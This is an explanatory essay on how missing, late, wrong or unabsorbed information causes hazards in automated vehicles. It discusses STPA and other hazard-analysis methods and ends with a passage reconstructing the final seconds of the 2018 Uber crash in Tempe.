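# Information-transfer failures between autonomous systems and people as a class of hazard

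## Controllers, feedback and situation awareness

An information-transfer failure occurs when information that one party needs to control a system safely does not reach that party in usable form. Such failures can occur with many kinds of machine, but they matter especially for automated road vehicles because so many parties share control. Software steers and brakes. A driver, or a remote employee of the company that runs the vehicle, steps in when the software reaches its limits. The company writes the software and the instructions, and a public authority decides whether the vehicle may use the road. Each party acts on an understanding of the situation that depends partly on what the others pass on, and if one party's understanding is wrong, the vehicle can kill someone even when none of its parts is broken.

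Safety engineers and psychologists have both studied how a picture of a situation forms and becomes inaccurate. The engineers treat every party, human or not, as a controller in a feedback loop, while the psychologists study what a person in charge of a machine has to notice and understand.

### The control loop

A controller is any party, whether a person, a program, a company or a ministry, that makes decisions and acts on a system, called the controlled process. It issues control actions (commands, instructions or rules) and receives feedback, which is information about the state of the process. The controller bases its decisions on a process model, its internal picture of that state. In software, this model may consist of a few stored variables. Engineers usually call a person's process model a mental model.

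A hypothetical car has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a person performing the driving task. The system works only on motorways, and the driver must take the wheel when the car issues a takeover request. Cameras and radar measure the position of the lane and the gap to the next vehicle. The software updates its stored values, calculates a steering angle and a braking force, and sends the commands. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats.

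*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to change the system's state, a model of the system, and a way to find out the system's state. The last two conditions concern information. A controller whose model no longer matches the system can follow its rules perfectly and still do something dangerous. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook of hazard analysis, give the example of a controller that treats a car as being in Park when it is in Reverse.

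Some drift is unavoidable because every control loop has delays. Sensors take readings at intervals, signals take time to travel, and heavy vehicles take time to slow down. The controller therefore always works from slightly old information and has to allow for that.

In the invented car, the driver is a second controller above the software. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes this as a general change in the work of drivers, pilots and firefighters, who used to perform tasks and now monitor machines that perform them. Leveson pointed out in 2004 that such a supervisor needs two models, one of the road and one of how the automation behaves. Surveys at the time suggested that many operators lacked a model of the automation.

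Under Leveson and Thomas's definitions, a takeover request is feedback to the driver, not a command. Control requires authority and responsibility for some higher goal, not just the power to trigger a response. A pilot who declares an emergency, for example, prompts air traffic control to act but does not control it. The driver supervises the software, so the request travels upwards. Misclassifying a message matters little, because the analyst will find the same problems, such as a missing or late message, one step further on. Reading too much into an arrow on the diagram is a worse mistake. An arrow means only that the designers intended to provide a channel. The analysis must establish whether anyone sends, hears or obeys the message.

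### From the car to the regulator

The same loop repeats at every level above the vehicle. Leveson drew it in 2004 for whole industries, with legislatures at the top, then regulators, then company management, and so on down to the machine. The diagram has two halves, one for development and one for operation, because the people who design a machine and the people who run it need to hear from each other. Any two levels should have one channel that carries constraints down and another that carries back reports of how well they hold.

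In a driverless fleet, the lowest control loop is inside the vehicle. Remote staff may form the next one. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice while it keeps driving itself, and that person sees the road only through what the vehicle transmits. The company controls both vehicles and staff through software releases, training and procedures, and it learns from driving logs and staff reports whether these work. The regulator controls the company through rules and permits. In Leveson's diagram, the feedback to the regulator includes accident and incident reports, maintenance reports, change reports and whistleblowers. Apart from the whistleblowers, most of this feedback comes from the company being regulated.

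A crash report updates a regulator's process model, roughly as a radar echo updates that of driving software. If the report leaves something out, the regulator bases its next rule or permit on a model that differs from the actual vehicle.

Control loops also get slower towards the top. A radar reading is a fraction of a second old, while a standard can take years to write or change. According to Leveson, the common remedy is to delegate decisions to lower levels, where information arrives sooner. That seems sensible, though it makes the regulator rely more on what the company chooses to report. The downward channel can also cause errors. Leveson and Thomas note that a manufacturer can now change an aircraft's software over the internet without the pilot's involvement. The pilot's mental model can then become wrong overnight, even if nothing in the cockpit looks different.

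### Accidents as failures of control

In older methods of safety analysis, an engineer lists the ways components can fail, estimates a probability for each, and links the failures into a chain. For example, a car's brakes fail, so it does not stop in time and hits the car in front. Engineers then improve safety by making the parts more reliable or putting barriers between the links. *An STPA Primer* (2013) traces this approach from Heinrich's domino model in the 1930s to Reason's Swiss cheese model in 1990. It accepts that the approach was good enough for electromechanical machines, which engineers could test more or less exhaustively before use.

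Software does not wear out, but it can be dangerous even when it does exactly what its specification demands every time, because the specification may have overlooked a situation. People do not simply fail at random either. Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that operators who supervise automation do the wrong thing because they are confused about the current state of the system.

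Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its basic unit is the constraint, such as the requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead. The control structure, which consists of all the controllers with their control actions and feedback, is meant to enforce these constraints, and an accident means that it did not. Broken parts are one of several possible reasons, so accidents caused by chains of failures are a special case. STAMP treats safety as a property of the whole system, so an engineer can state how reliable a valve is by itself but has to consider the plant around it to judge whether it is safe.

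Analyzing controllers and feedback is useful for studying lost information. An analyst who works through a list of components may never find a message that nobody sent, because no component is broken.

It is less clear how much better this works in practice. Leveson and Thomas claim that System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, in every comparison, but they are judging their own method. In 2026 Leveson conceded that very few scientific comparisons exist with HAZOP, the process industry's standard technique, which searches for deviations from intended operating conditions. In the best comparison that Leveson could cite, two expert teams analysed the same gas-removal unit at a fertiliser plant without knowing of the flaws that operation had since exposed. The HAZOP team, more than twice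 the size of the other, produced 436 recommended actions but missed the critical flaw, which the STPA team found. HAZOP had also given too little attention to missing feedback that controllers needed for safe decisions. One plant is not enough to rank the methods in general, but this neglect of feedback is consistent with STAMP's argument.

### The four steps of STPA

The analysis starts from losses, meaning any outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, such as a death, an injury or a blocked street. The analysts then work back to hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions. For the invented car, one hazard is that the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from other vehicles and obstacles. Leveson and Thomas do not count "brake failure" or "operator is distracted" as hazards, because these are causes of hazards. By that rule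 missing information would also be a cause, though this is open to dispute. The analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint, here that the vehicle must keep a safe distance.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which is where missing feedback first shows up. For each controller, they ask what it is responsible for, what it must know to do that, and what signal could supply the knowledge. The driver is responsible for taking the wheel when the software reaches its limits, so the driver must know that a limit is near, and something in the car has to announce it in time. If the diagram shows a controller with a responsibility but no matching feedback, the engineers have found a flaw before anyone has built anything.

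The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, meaning control actions that create a hazard in some context. There are four types. For the driver's action of taking the wheel they look like this:

- Withholding the action: the driver leaves the wheel alone while the lane ends ahead.
- Giving it: the driver grabs the wheel while the software is steering round an obstacle.
- Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order: the driver takes the wheel after the car has reached the traffic cones.
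- Stopping it too soon or holding it too long: the driver takes the wheel and lets go before the software can steer again.

Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete. In each type, safety depends on the context, since nobody would build in a command that was always unsafe. The context has to describe the real situation ("the lane ends ahead"), never a mistaken belief about it, because the last step covers mistaken beliefs.

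In that step, analysts look for causes. A loss scenario describes the causes that lead to an unsafe control action or keep a sound one from taking effect. The table lists the handbook's categories. The examples are invented, and the right-hand column is a judgement about which categories concern information.

| Category of loss scenario | Example in the car | Does it concern information? |
|---|---|---|
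| Physical failure of the controller | The driving computer loses power | No |
| Inadequate control algorithm | The software tolerates too long a stretch without lane markings before it requests a takeover | Mostly no |
| Unsafe input from another controller | The manufacturer sends an update that permits speeds too high for the cameras | Sometimes, if the manufacturer acted on bad data |
| Inadequate process model | The driver takes the system to be steering after it has switched off | Yes |
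| Inadequate feedback or other information | Mud covers a camera | Yes |
| Trouble on the path from controller to process | A steering command never reaches the steering motor | Yes if the message goes astray, no if the motor breaks |
| Trouble in the controlled process | The tyres lose their grip on ice | No, as a rule |

The word "mostly" in the second row allows for a flaw that Leveson and Thomas describe as common, in which a controller assumes its previous command succeeded. The flaw is in the controller's decision rules, but it causes harm when there is no feedback to correct the assumption.

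Most information-transfer failures fall under the process model and its feedback. Leveson and Thomas give four reasons why a process model stops matching reality: the controller receives incorrect information, misreads or ignores correct information, does not receive information when needed because it is delayed or lost, or needs information that the design never provided. The analyst then has to trace each reason to its own cause further down the loop. For example, feedback may be missing because the sensor's reading did not arrive, because the sensor sent none, or because it had nothing to detect. Even an accurate reading can mislead, as when locked wheels on a sliding aircraft show a speed of zero. The most common mistake at this stage is to stop at a list of single factors such as "sensor failure", which hides how several factors combine.

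### Situation awareness

Psychologists call much the same thing in a person situation awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the standard account in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibration cues for drivers, quotes Endsley's definition in full. Level 1 is perception of the elements around a person "within a volume of time and space", level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future". For example, a driver sees a row of cones at level 1, understands that the lane is about to end at level 2, and predicts when the car will reach the cones at level 3.

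Endsley argued that attention and working memory limit how much of this anyone can manage, so displaying information does not ensure that people take it in. *Buzz Buzz* lists poor vigilance, over-reliance, limited information about the system and low mental engagement as reasons why drivers lose awareness while the car drives, and adds that other activities aggravate all of them. According to *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of readiness for takeovers, drivers who only monitor the car for a long time can also recognise hazards later and make worse decisions.

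Leveson and Thomas complain that people cite situation awareness as a cause of accidents without defining it. In their account, the problem is that the person's mental model, which is the human version of a process model, does not match the real state. That seems right, but the three levels of situation awareness also show where the mismatch arises. One driver may not have seen the cones, another may have seen them but taken them for works on the verge, and a third may have understood them but misjudged the distance. All three have false mental models, but a louder alarm would mainly help the first.

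The levels of situation awareness also apply to software. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) places situation awareness between a vehicle's perception and its planning, with the third level, predicting what other road users will do, extending well into planning. Engineers can therefore ask whether the driving system, like the driver, detected the cones, classified them correctly and predicted what would follow.

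### Four forms of failure

The information a controller needs can be absent, late or wrong, or the controller can fail to take in information that arrives correct and on time. These four failures rearrange the four reasons that Leveson and Thomas give for a faulty process model. Leveson and Thomas group delay with loss, but the two should be separated because a late message at least shows that the channel exists. A lost message and a message that no designer provided for can both be classed as absent, because either way the controller lacks the information.

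Other work comes close to the same division. The University of York's guidance, *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, considers what happens if a car's radar sensor does not provide data, provides a false speed, provides data too late or stops too soon. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a drone controlled by a neural network that had learned to fly by trial and error. Nobody can simply read off the process model of such a network, so the method tests it from outside by adding noise to the sensor readings, blocking up to half of the field of view and introducing delays of up to five frames. These correspond to wrong, absent and late information. Neither list includes information that arrives intact but has no effect, perhaps because both cover the sensor and that failure happens further into the system.

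Suppose the invented car is travelling at 120 kilometres an hour while its driver reads, and roadworks close its lane 400 metres ahead. The car covers about 33 metres every second, so the driver has 12 seconds to take over.

In the first version, the driver receives no information about the closure. The software may detect the closure and issue the request, but the loudspeaker has failed and the driver is not looking at the display. Or the designers may not have given the car a way to recognise a closed lane, so it issues no request. In both cases, the driver's mental model is still that the car is steering and the road is clear.

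The information may instead come late. Suppose the software registers roadworks only after many consecutive camera images show them, which is a reasonable guard against false alarms. The request is then accurate but comes 100 metres before the cones, with three seconds left.

A takeover request can also contain wrong information. For example, it may come in good time but wrongly give the distance as two kilometres because the car's map is out of date. The driver then thinks there is a whole minute left and finishes reading a page.

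Finally, the driver may fail to take in a request that is prompt and correct. This can happen at each of Endsley's three levels. The driver may not notice the chime, may notice it but mistake it for a telephone, or may understand it but misjudge how far the car will travel before they have looked up from their reading and made sense of the road again.

In every case, the unsafe control action is that the driver takes the wheel too late or never. If an investigator records only that the driver did not respond, the record will not show which problem caused it or how to fix it. For example, a new loudspeaker would not correct an outdated map.

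The software must also receive information from the driver. It should give up control only after it has detected that the driver is holding the wheel. Without that signal, the car should seek a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state for an automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip. If a knee resting against the wheel produces the signal, the software has wrong information and gives up control when nobody has taken over.

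The form a failure takes depends on whose control loop one examines. With the old map, the software's information is late, because news of the roadworks has not reached it yet, and the driver's is wrong, because the driver reads the false distance. If nobody reports the episode to the manufacturer, the information is absent for the manufacturer and for any regulator that relies on its reports.

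## Is missing information a hazard or a cause?

Suppose the hypothetical car can no longer detect the lane markings in a bend and its automated driving system switches itself off. The car should display a status message that automated driving has ended, but the message never reaches the driver. The driver keeps reading, and nobody is steering.

Engineers would record missing information differently depending on their method of analysis, some as a failed part and others as a deviation from the intended design. In STPA it comes in only at the last step, among the causes, yet several published STPA analyses put it at the top, among the hazards. The placement matters because engineers derive their main safety requirements from the hazards, and they find a cause only if they trace the problem back far enough.

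### One lost message in five kinds of analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the parts of a machine and how each can fail, then works upwards to the effects. The analyst also scores each failure mode for severity, occurrence and detectability and combines the scores into a risk priority number, as Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) of the carmaker BYD explain in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA*. In the invented car, "display does not show the status message" would be a failure mode of the display, and its effect would be that the driver does not know that nobody is steering. But if the designers never planned a status message, the FMEA table has no row for it.

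A fault tree runs the other way, starting from the event to avoid, here "the car leaves its lane with nobody steering", and breaking it down through AND and OR gates into basic events. This event happens if the system switches off AND the driver doesn't take the wheel. The driver might not take the wheel because the message gets lost OR because the driver misses it. The lost message is a basic event. If the analyst knows the probabilities of all the basic events, they can use the tree to calculate the probability that the car leaves its lane with nobody steering.

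Suppose the system switches off unexpectedly once in 10,000 hours of driving, and one in 1,000 of the messages alerting the driver gets lost. If the two events are independent, a lost message would leave the car with no one steering once in ten million hours. But if a loose connector cuts the power to both the driving computer and the display, the message is lost every time the connector causes a shutdown, and the true rate could be up to a thousand times higher. The analyst can add the connector to the fault tree only if they think of it.

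HAZOP analysts combine each item of a design with a set of guide words. *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Hawkins's guidance from the University of York, gives a set for automated driving with separate words for perception, planning and action. For example, "no" and "erroneous" apply to perception, and "absent" and "wrong" to action. An analyst who combines "absent" with "status message" identifies the missing message and records it as a deviation. This works even when nothing has broken, provided that the message is on the list of items.

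The international standard ISO 21448 affects where carmakers record the problem. The older ISO 26262 covers failures of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 adds hazards that arise without a fault, from performance limits and misuse, as Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) note in *UniSTPA*, an analysis of driving software that learns the whole task from data. Which standard applies to the lost message therefore depends on why it was lost. A broken cable falls under ISO 26262. If the software did not detect that it had lost the lane, the problem is a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448. ISO 21448 would also cover a message shown as a small grey icon that most drivers overlook, though engineers would treat that as a human-interface problem.

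In STPA, the lost message is part of a loss scenario, as one reason the driver's process model is wrong. But practice varies. Hawkins reproduces an STPA of adaptive cruise control in which the radar's data is classed as a control action, so missing radar data appears a step earlier, as an unsafe control action of the type "Not Given".

| Approach | Where the lost message goes | When analysts would leave it out |
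|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Failure mode of the display or data link | The design never included a message |
| Fault tree | Basic event below "driver does not take the wheel" | Nobody thinks of it while breaking down the top event |
| HAZOP | Deviation, from "absent" plus "status message" | The message is not on the list of items |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiency or interface problem | A part broke, so ISO 26262 applies |
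| STPA | Loss scenario, under missing feedback | Nobody works out what the driver needs to know |

Zhong and colleagues compare these methods, apart from the ISO standard, and so do Kou and colleagues. Both groups rate FMEA and fault trees poor at analysing how people and machines interact, HAZOP middling, and STPA the best of the four. They disagree about when to use STPA, which Zhong and colleagues assign to early design and Kou and colleagues to the later phases of development. Both were proposing their own extensions of STPA, and their ratings are judgements, not measurements.

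### The rule and its exceptions

Leveson and Thomas set three criteria for a hazard in their *STPA Handbook*. It must be a state of the whole system, not of a component or the environment, it must lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions, and it must be something to prevent. The last criterion excludes "aircraft in flight", because an aircraft has to fly to be useful. Their examples of causes that people mistake for hazards include "brake failure not annunciated", which is much the same fault as the lost status message.

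Their reason is practical, since an analyst who begins with one cause will tend to overlook the others. If the hazard is "the car does not inform the driver", the analysis will focus on informing the driver and may miss a fainted driver or jammed steering. Leveson and Thomas also advise against listing more than about seven to ten hazards, and a modern car sends far more kinds of message than that.

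Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues (2016) followed the rule in *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving*. They analysed a research car that was to drive in a competition convoy, exchanging radio messages with other teams' vehicles. All seven of their hazards are either insufficient distances or excessive accelerations. A lost radio message appears only in a causal scenario, in which the car's own perception fails at the same moment and the cruise control has no vehicle ahead to adapt to.

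Leveson and Thomas give "Satellite is unable to collect scientific data" as an example of a proper hazard, one that leads to the loss of the mission. Here the missing information is itself the hazard. This fits their criteria because the satellite's purpose is to collect data. They exclude faults that belong to a part of the system, not missing information as such. What counts as a part depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary, and they accept that a system is an abstraction conceived by the analyst.

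Some of the disagreement is about what "hazard" means. Zhong and colleagues follow the automotive standards in defining a hazard as a potential source of injury. They define a vehicle hazard as an abnormality in one of the vehicle's functions that may injure someone, and their list of functions includes the information on the instrument panel, so a missing status message could well qualify. Different definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, though, because the next analysis adopts Leveson and Thomas's definition and still lists a communication failure as a hazard.

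### Poor communication at a crossroads

In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *STPA for Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Traffic Systems*, Ejaz and Chikonde (2022) studied a crossroads without traffic lights that driverless cars share with ordinary cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Their control structure extends up to the vehicle manufacturers and the road authority. Such a crossroads has 32 points where paths merge, diverge or cross, and because there are no lights to show who goes first, people rely on reading one another's intentions.

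The losses go well beyond injury and damage to property. Ejaz and Chikonde include lost travel time and harm to the reputations of the road authority and the manufacturers. They list six hazards:

- illegal driving manoeuvres
- poor communication of intent
- misunderstanding, wrong judgement and wrong decisions
- failure to keep a safe distance from surrounding infrastructure
- failure to keep a safe distance from other traffic
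- unreliable automated driving functions

Only the two about distance clearly meet Leveson and Thomas's criteria for a hazard. Poor communication of intent, which includes gestures, eye contact and signals, is a reason two cars might enter the junction together. The authors' emphasis on it is still understandable, since they cite accident statistics that attribute 89 per cent of crashes at intersections to driver error, often because one driver makes a false assumption about what another will do.

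The same fault then reappears among the unsafe control actions and again among their causes. Six of the eleven unsafe control actions in the thesis concern intent. In three, the driverless car fails to signal its intent, signals it misleadingly or signals it late. In the other three, it receives other people's signals late, in a misleading form or not at all, although receiving a signal is not a control action by Leveson and Thomas's definition. The causes include a driverless car that cannot use its turn signals or horn, a cyclist who gives no sign, and a second driverless car that signals late. This chain is nearly circular, since communication is poor because the car does not communicate, and it does not communicate because it cannot signal.

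In their thesis, Ejaz and Chikonde count 73 causal factors, which range from dirt on the lane markings to poor funding of the road authority. One is that manufacturers do not regularly send the authority updated reports on how their vehicles perform. Another is that road users give no feedback on traffic laws. Ejaz and Chikonde therefore treat a failure to pass information to the authority as a cause, but they treat a failure to pass it between road users as a hazard and give no reason for the difference.

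To rank the causes, they built a network of 84 nodes, one for each causal factor and unsafe control action, with 198 arrows from cause to effect. They then calculated each node's betweenness, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others. For a node v, the standard formula is

b(v) = Σ σ(s,t | v) / σ(s,t),

where σ(s,t) is the number of shortest paths from node s to node t, σ(s,t | v) is the number of those that pass through v, and the sum runs over all pairs of other nodes. A high score suggests that removing the factor would cut many routes to a hazard. The top causal factor was number 5, which the text describes as the road authority's inadequate maintenance and management of infrastructure.

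This result is shaky. The appendix lists 72 factors instead of 73, and in that list factor 5 is the manufacturer's inadequate design of the automation, while factor 2 is the authority's poor road management. If the numbering changed, a different organisation may be responsible for the top factor.

The ranking would be hard to interpret even if the numbers were correct. Ejaz and Chikonde noticed that general factors tended to score higher, which is expected because "poor road management" connects to missing signs, faded markings and overgrown trees, while one missing sign connects to very little. Betweenness also gives a score of zero to any factor with no listed cause, since no path can pass through it, so poor funding could cause half the problems on the list and still rank last. And if a fault appears both as a cause and as an unsafe control action, the network gains nodes and arrows without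 adding information about the crossroads.

### Missing explanations as psychological hazards

The case for calling missing information a hazard is stronger when the harm is psychological. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to losses such as the loss of trust, predictability and the feeling of being in control. In its example, a highly automated car turns into a narrow street at dawn, on a wet road lined with parked cars. A dog pulls a pedestrian out from between the parked cars, and both stop short at the edge of the street. The automated car could slow down and steer round them, but it makes an emergency stop. It hits nobody, but the occupant is startled and worries that another car will hit theirs from behind.

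Three of the eight hazards in this analysis concern information. The driver may lack awareness of the situation, the automated driving system may give no explanation, and the system may lack awareness because its data are wrong. An analyst who listed only distances and speeds would notice little beyond the risk of being hit from behind, and would miss that much of the occupant's distress comes from not knowing why the car stopped.

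Sirgabsou and colleagues record the missing explanation at every level of their analysis. They list "loss of explainability" as a loss, "lack of explanation" as a hazard, and not explaining an emergency stop as an unsafe control action. One cause they give for that action is a software bug that prevents the car from showing or sounding the feedback. Of these four entries, only the bug is something specific an engineer can repair.

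The same team's earlier paper, *AV-PsySafe* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2024), has a better formulation. It defines a hazard as a potential source of psychological harm, and one hazard it lists is that the system makes a sudden manoeuvre without informing the driver. This is much closer to a state of the whole system than "lack of explanation" is, because it includes both the car's movement and the driver's not knowing the reason for it. Another listed hazard is that the driver misinterprets information from the system. Leveson and Thomas would put this among the causes, since the information arrives but is not taken in.

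These analyses treat missing information as a hazard when road users, the people in the car or the driving software lack it. None of them does so when a manufacturer or a policymaker lacks it. The missing performance reports in the Chalmers thesis come closest, but the thesis lists them as causes.

### Both choices tested on the lost message

For the car in the bend, an analyst who follows Leveson and Thomas would name the hazard "the car does not stay in its lane". The unsafe control action is that the driver does not take the wheel in a bend after automated driving has ended. The lost message is one of several possible causes. The driver may also have fainted, or heard the chime and mistaken it for a fuel warning. After comparing these causes, engineers may decide not to depend on the message and have the car slow to a stop whenever it detects no hands on the wheel.

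The drawback is that this scatters the message across the analysis. A faulty data link to the display could explain why the driver does not steer, does not brake, or lets go of the wheel too soon. It would appear under each of these, and in a list of a thousand causes nobody may notice that a single link accounts for dozens. This is also double-counting, but the entries are at least all of the same kind, and an analyst can search for them.

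If an analyst defines the hazard as "the driver does not know that automated driving has ended", the analysis lists the problem separately, and somebody has to deal with it. The analysis also covers cases in which nobody crashes but the driver is badly frightened. The matching safety constraint is "the driver must know that automated driving has ended". A manufacturer could satisfy this with a louder chime and still have a car that leaves the road when the driver has fainted. If the analyst also lists "the system does not inform the driver" as an unsafe control action and "the display shows no message" as a cause, the analysis records the same fault three times.

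This wording meets two of the three criteria: the condition it describes would lead to a loss in a sharp enough bend, and it is something to prevent. It fails the third because it describes only the driver. When the loss is a crash, missing information is therefore better treated as a cause. It can reasonably be treated as a hazard if people regard not knowing as a loss in itself, as the occupant in the narrow street might, or if the system exists to deliver information.

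"The regulator lacks data" has the same defect, since it describes one controller. In Leveson and Thomas's template, a hazard consists of a system, an unsafe condition and a link to losses. If the system is a driverless fleet, the company that runs it and the regulator that licenses it, the hazard could be "driverless vehicles operate on public roads in conditions where they do not yield to other traffic", and the linked losses would be death and injury. An unsafe control action would be that the regulator leaves a permit unchanged while the vehicles repeatedly fail to yield in heavy rain. The missing data belong in the loss scenario, which explains why the regulator did so. The company may have failed to report the incidents, reported them after the permit came up for renewal, or described them wrongly. Or the regulator may have received an accurate report and not understood it.

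Restating the problem in this way also shows that better data would not be enough on its own. A regulator that knew everything about the fleet but had no power to change the permit would still have to leave the vehicles on the road in the rain.

Someone who designs reporting rules might instead draw the boundary around the reporting scheme. The hazard would then be "the scheme does not give the regulator an accurate account of every serious crash", and the loss would be a loss of public oversight. As in the satellite example, this choice is legitimate if the people concerned value oversight for its own sake. If they value it only because it prevents crashes, the missing account is a cause.

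### What STPA finds that other methods miss

Leveson and Thomas describe flight simulators whose brake pedals break, although the pedals in the real aircraft do not. An aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator software did not reproduce this movement, so pilots pressed the pedals harder and for longer than they needed to. Leveson and Thomas consider it better to program the missing movement than to fit stronger pedals, which an engineer who looked only for failed parts might order.

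Their worked example of automatic aircraft brakes shows the same thing in more detail. The brake controller does not brake after landing because it has received no indication of touchdown. They give five possible reasons: the wheels may skim over water on a wet runway, software filtering may delay the wheel-speed signal, a crosswind landing may produce conflicting indications of whether the aircraft is on the ground, the wheel-speed sensors may have failed, or the air/ground switches may have failed. Only the last two involve a broken part. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas claims more generally that fault trees overlook flawed requirements, software errors and harmful interactions between components.

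Comparisons on road vehicles support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence than they might seem. Hawkins reports on an American government study of a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. The HAZOP applied seven guide words to 24 functions and produced 113 hazardous malfunctions, while the STPA produced more than 1,000 causal factors. The difference between these counts doesn't measure thoroughness, because a single malfunction can have dozens of causes.

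Zhong and colleagues cite another comparison, in which STPA identified many types of failure in automated vehicles and covered factors that crossed from one system to another. They add that STPA can include human error and that fault trees and FMEA cannot. This overstates the difference, since their own description of fault trees allows human errors as events. A fault tree can include a driver who misses a message, but the method has no routine for working out which message the driver needed.

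### Dependence on the analysts

STPA has such a routine for the control structure, but its last step, the search for causes, is much looser. Oscarsson and colleagues held workshops of four to six people and found the first steps well structured. They describe the last step as brainstorming that ended when nobody could think of any more causes, even though participants had lists of common ones. How complete the result was therefore depended on the participants' expertise and imagination. Hawkins likewise calls this step the most challenging and says no systematic method exists for it.

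One reply, which Oscarsson and colleagues make themselves, is that other methods have attracted the same criticism. Another is that training helps. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) contrasts a course of under five and a half hours, which leads to superficial analysis, with about 40 hours of practical instruction, after which participants must satisfy 25 criteria on a real system. The longer training may well produce better analyses, but the need for it suggests that their quality depends heavily on the analyst.

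Even a skilled analyst needs information about the system. Ejaz and Chikonde tried and failed to get vehicle design details from private companies, so they built their control structure from published literature. They admit that some of the causes they found were already known, but they think they would not have found others without STPA.

Analysts can also draw the control structure too narrowly. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 studies of systems that use machine learning. Only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation, so the other 29 would have had no natural place to include a gap in the training data. To address this, Kou and colleagues extended the control structure back to data collection and model training. They report that an analysis of operation alone would have missed most of the unsafe control actions they found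 in those stages.

### The missing probabilities

STPA does not estimate likelihood. Ejaz and Chikonde regard this as a weakness and call for a "probabilistic link" between causes and unsafe control actions. Their complaint is serious for a company that has 1,000 causal factors and can afford to deal with only 50.

Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave out probabilities. They describe STPA as a worst-case method and tell analysts to record an unsafe control action even if a backup exists, because the backup may not work. Analysts can set priorities using the losses instead, since stakeholders can rank the losses and every finding traces back to at least one. Probabilities can also mislead when analysts study information-transfer failures. An engineer can measure how often a loudspeaker fails, but if nobody designed a warning for closed lanes, the warning will be absent every time. A probability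 calculated from the loudspeaker alone would look precise but omit the missing warning, which is the larger problem.

Several teams have tried to add a ranking anyway. Zhong and colleagues rate unsafe control actions by severity, exposure and controllability, as ISO 26262 does for hazards. Oscarsson and colleagues had already used this approach to rate the safety constraints they derived from their 98 unsafe control actions. The research car had no airbags or backup system, and it used nearly all its controllers in every scenario, so almost all the constraints received the highest rating. The ratings may have been accurate, but they didn't help the team decide where to start. Other researchers in the survey by Qi and colleagues combined STPA with fault trees or with methods that estimate human reliability.

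Senczyszyn and colleagues estimate the likelihood of each loss scenario more directly, from the tests on their drone. This suits software that can fly the same mission thousands of times in simulation. It is much harder to see how such tests could estimate how often a company will leave something out of a crash report.

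## A safety driver who was not watching: Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted to test its automated driving system. An Uber employee, the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down until about a second before the crash.

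The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had an unusually complete record of the crash. The software had logged how it classified Herzberg and the path it predicted for her, and a camera had filmed the operator. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) therefore lets readers compare the information the software and the operator had at each moment. Investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure.

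### The last six seconds

The converted Volvo carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

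Whenever the software reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions and so lost track of how the object had been moving. The software also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
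|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; class: vehicle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Class: other, stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Class: vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Class: vehicle, expected to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Class alternates between vehicle and other | Looking down |
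| 2.6 | Class: bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Class: bicycle, expected to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Class: other, stationary, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Class: bicycle, in the car's path; identifies an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down; hears no alert |
| About 1 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up |
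| 0.2 | Plans a gradual slowdown | Hears an alert |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator is steering | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at about 63 km/h | |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. Within 0.3 seconds, that was no longer possible.

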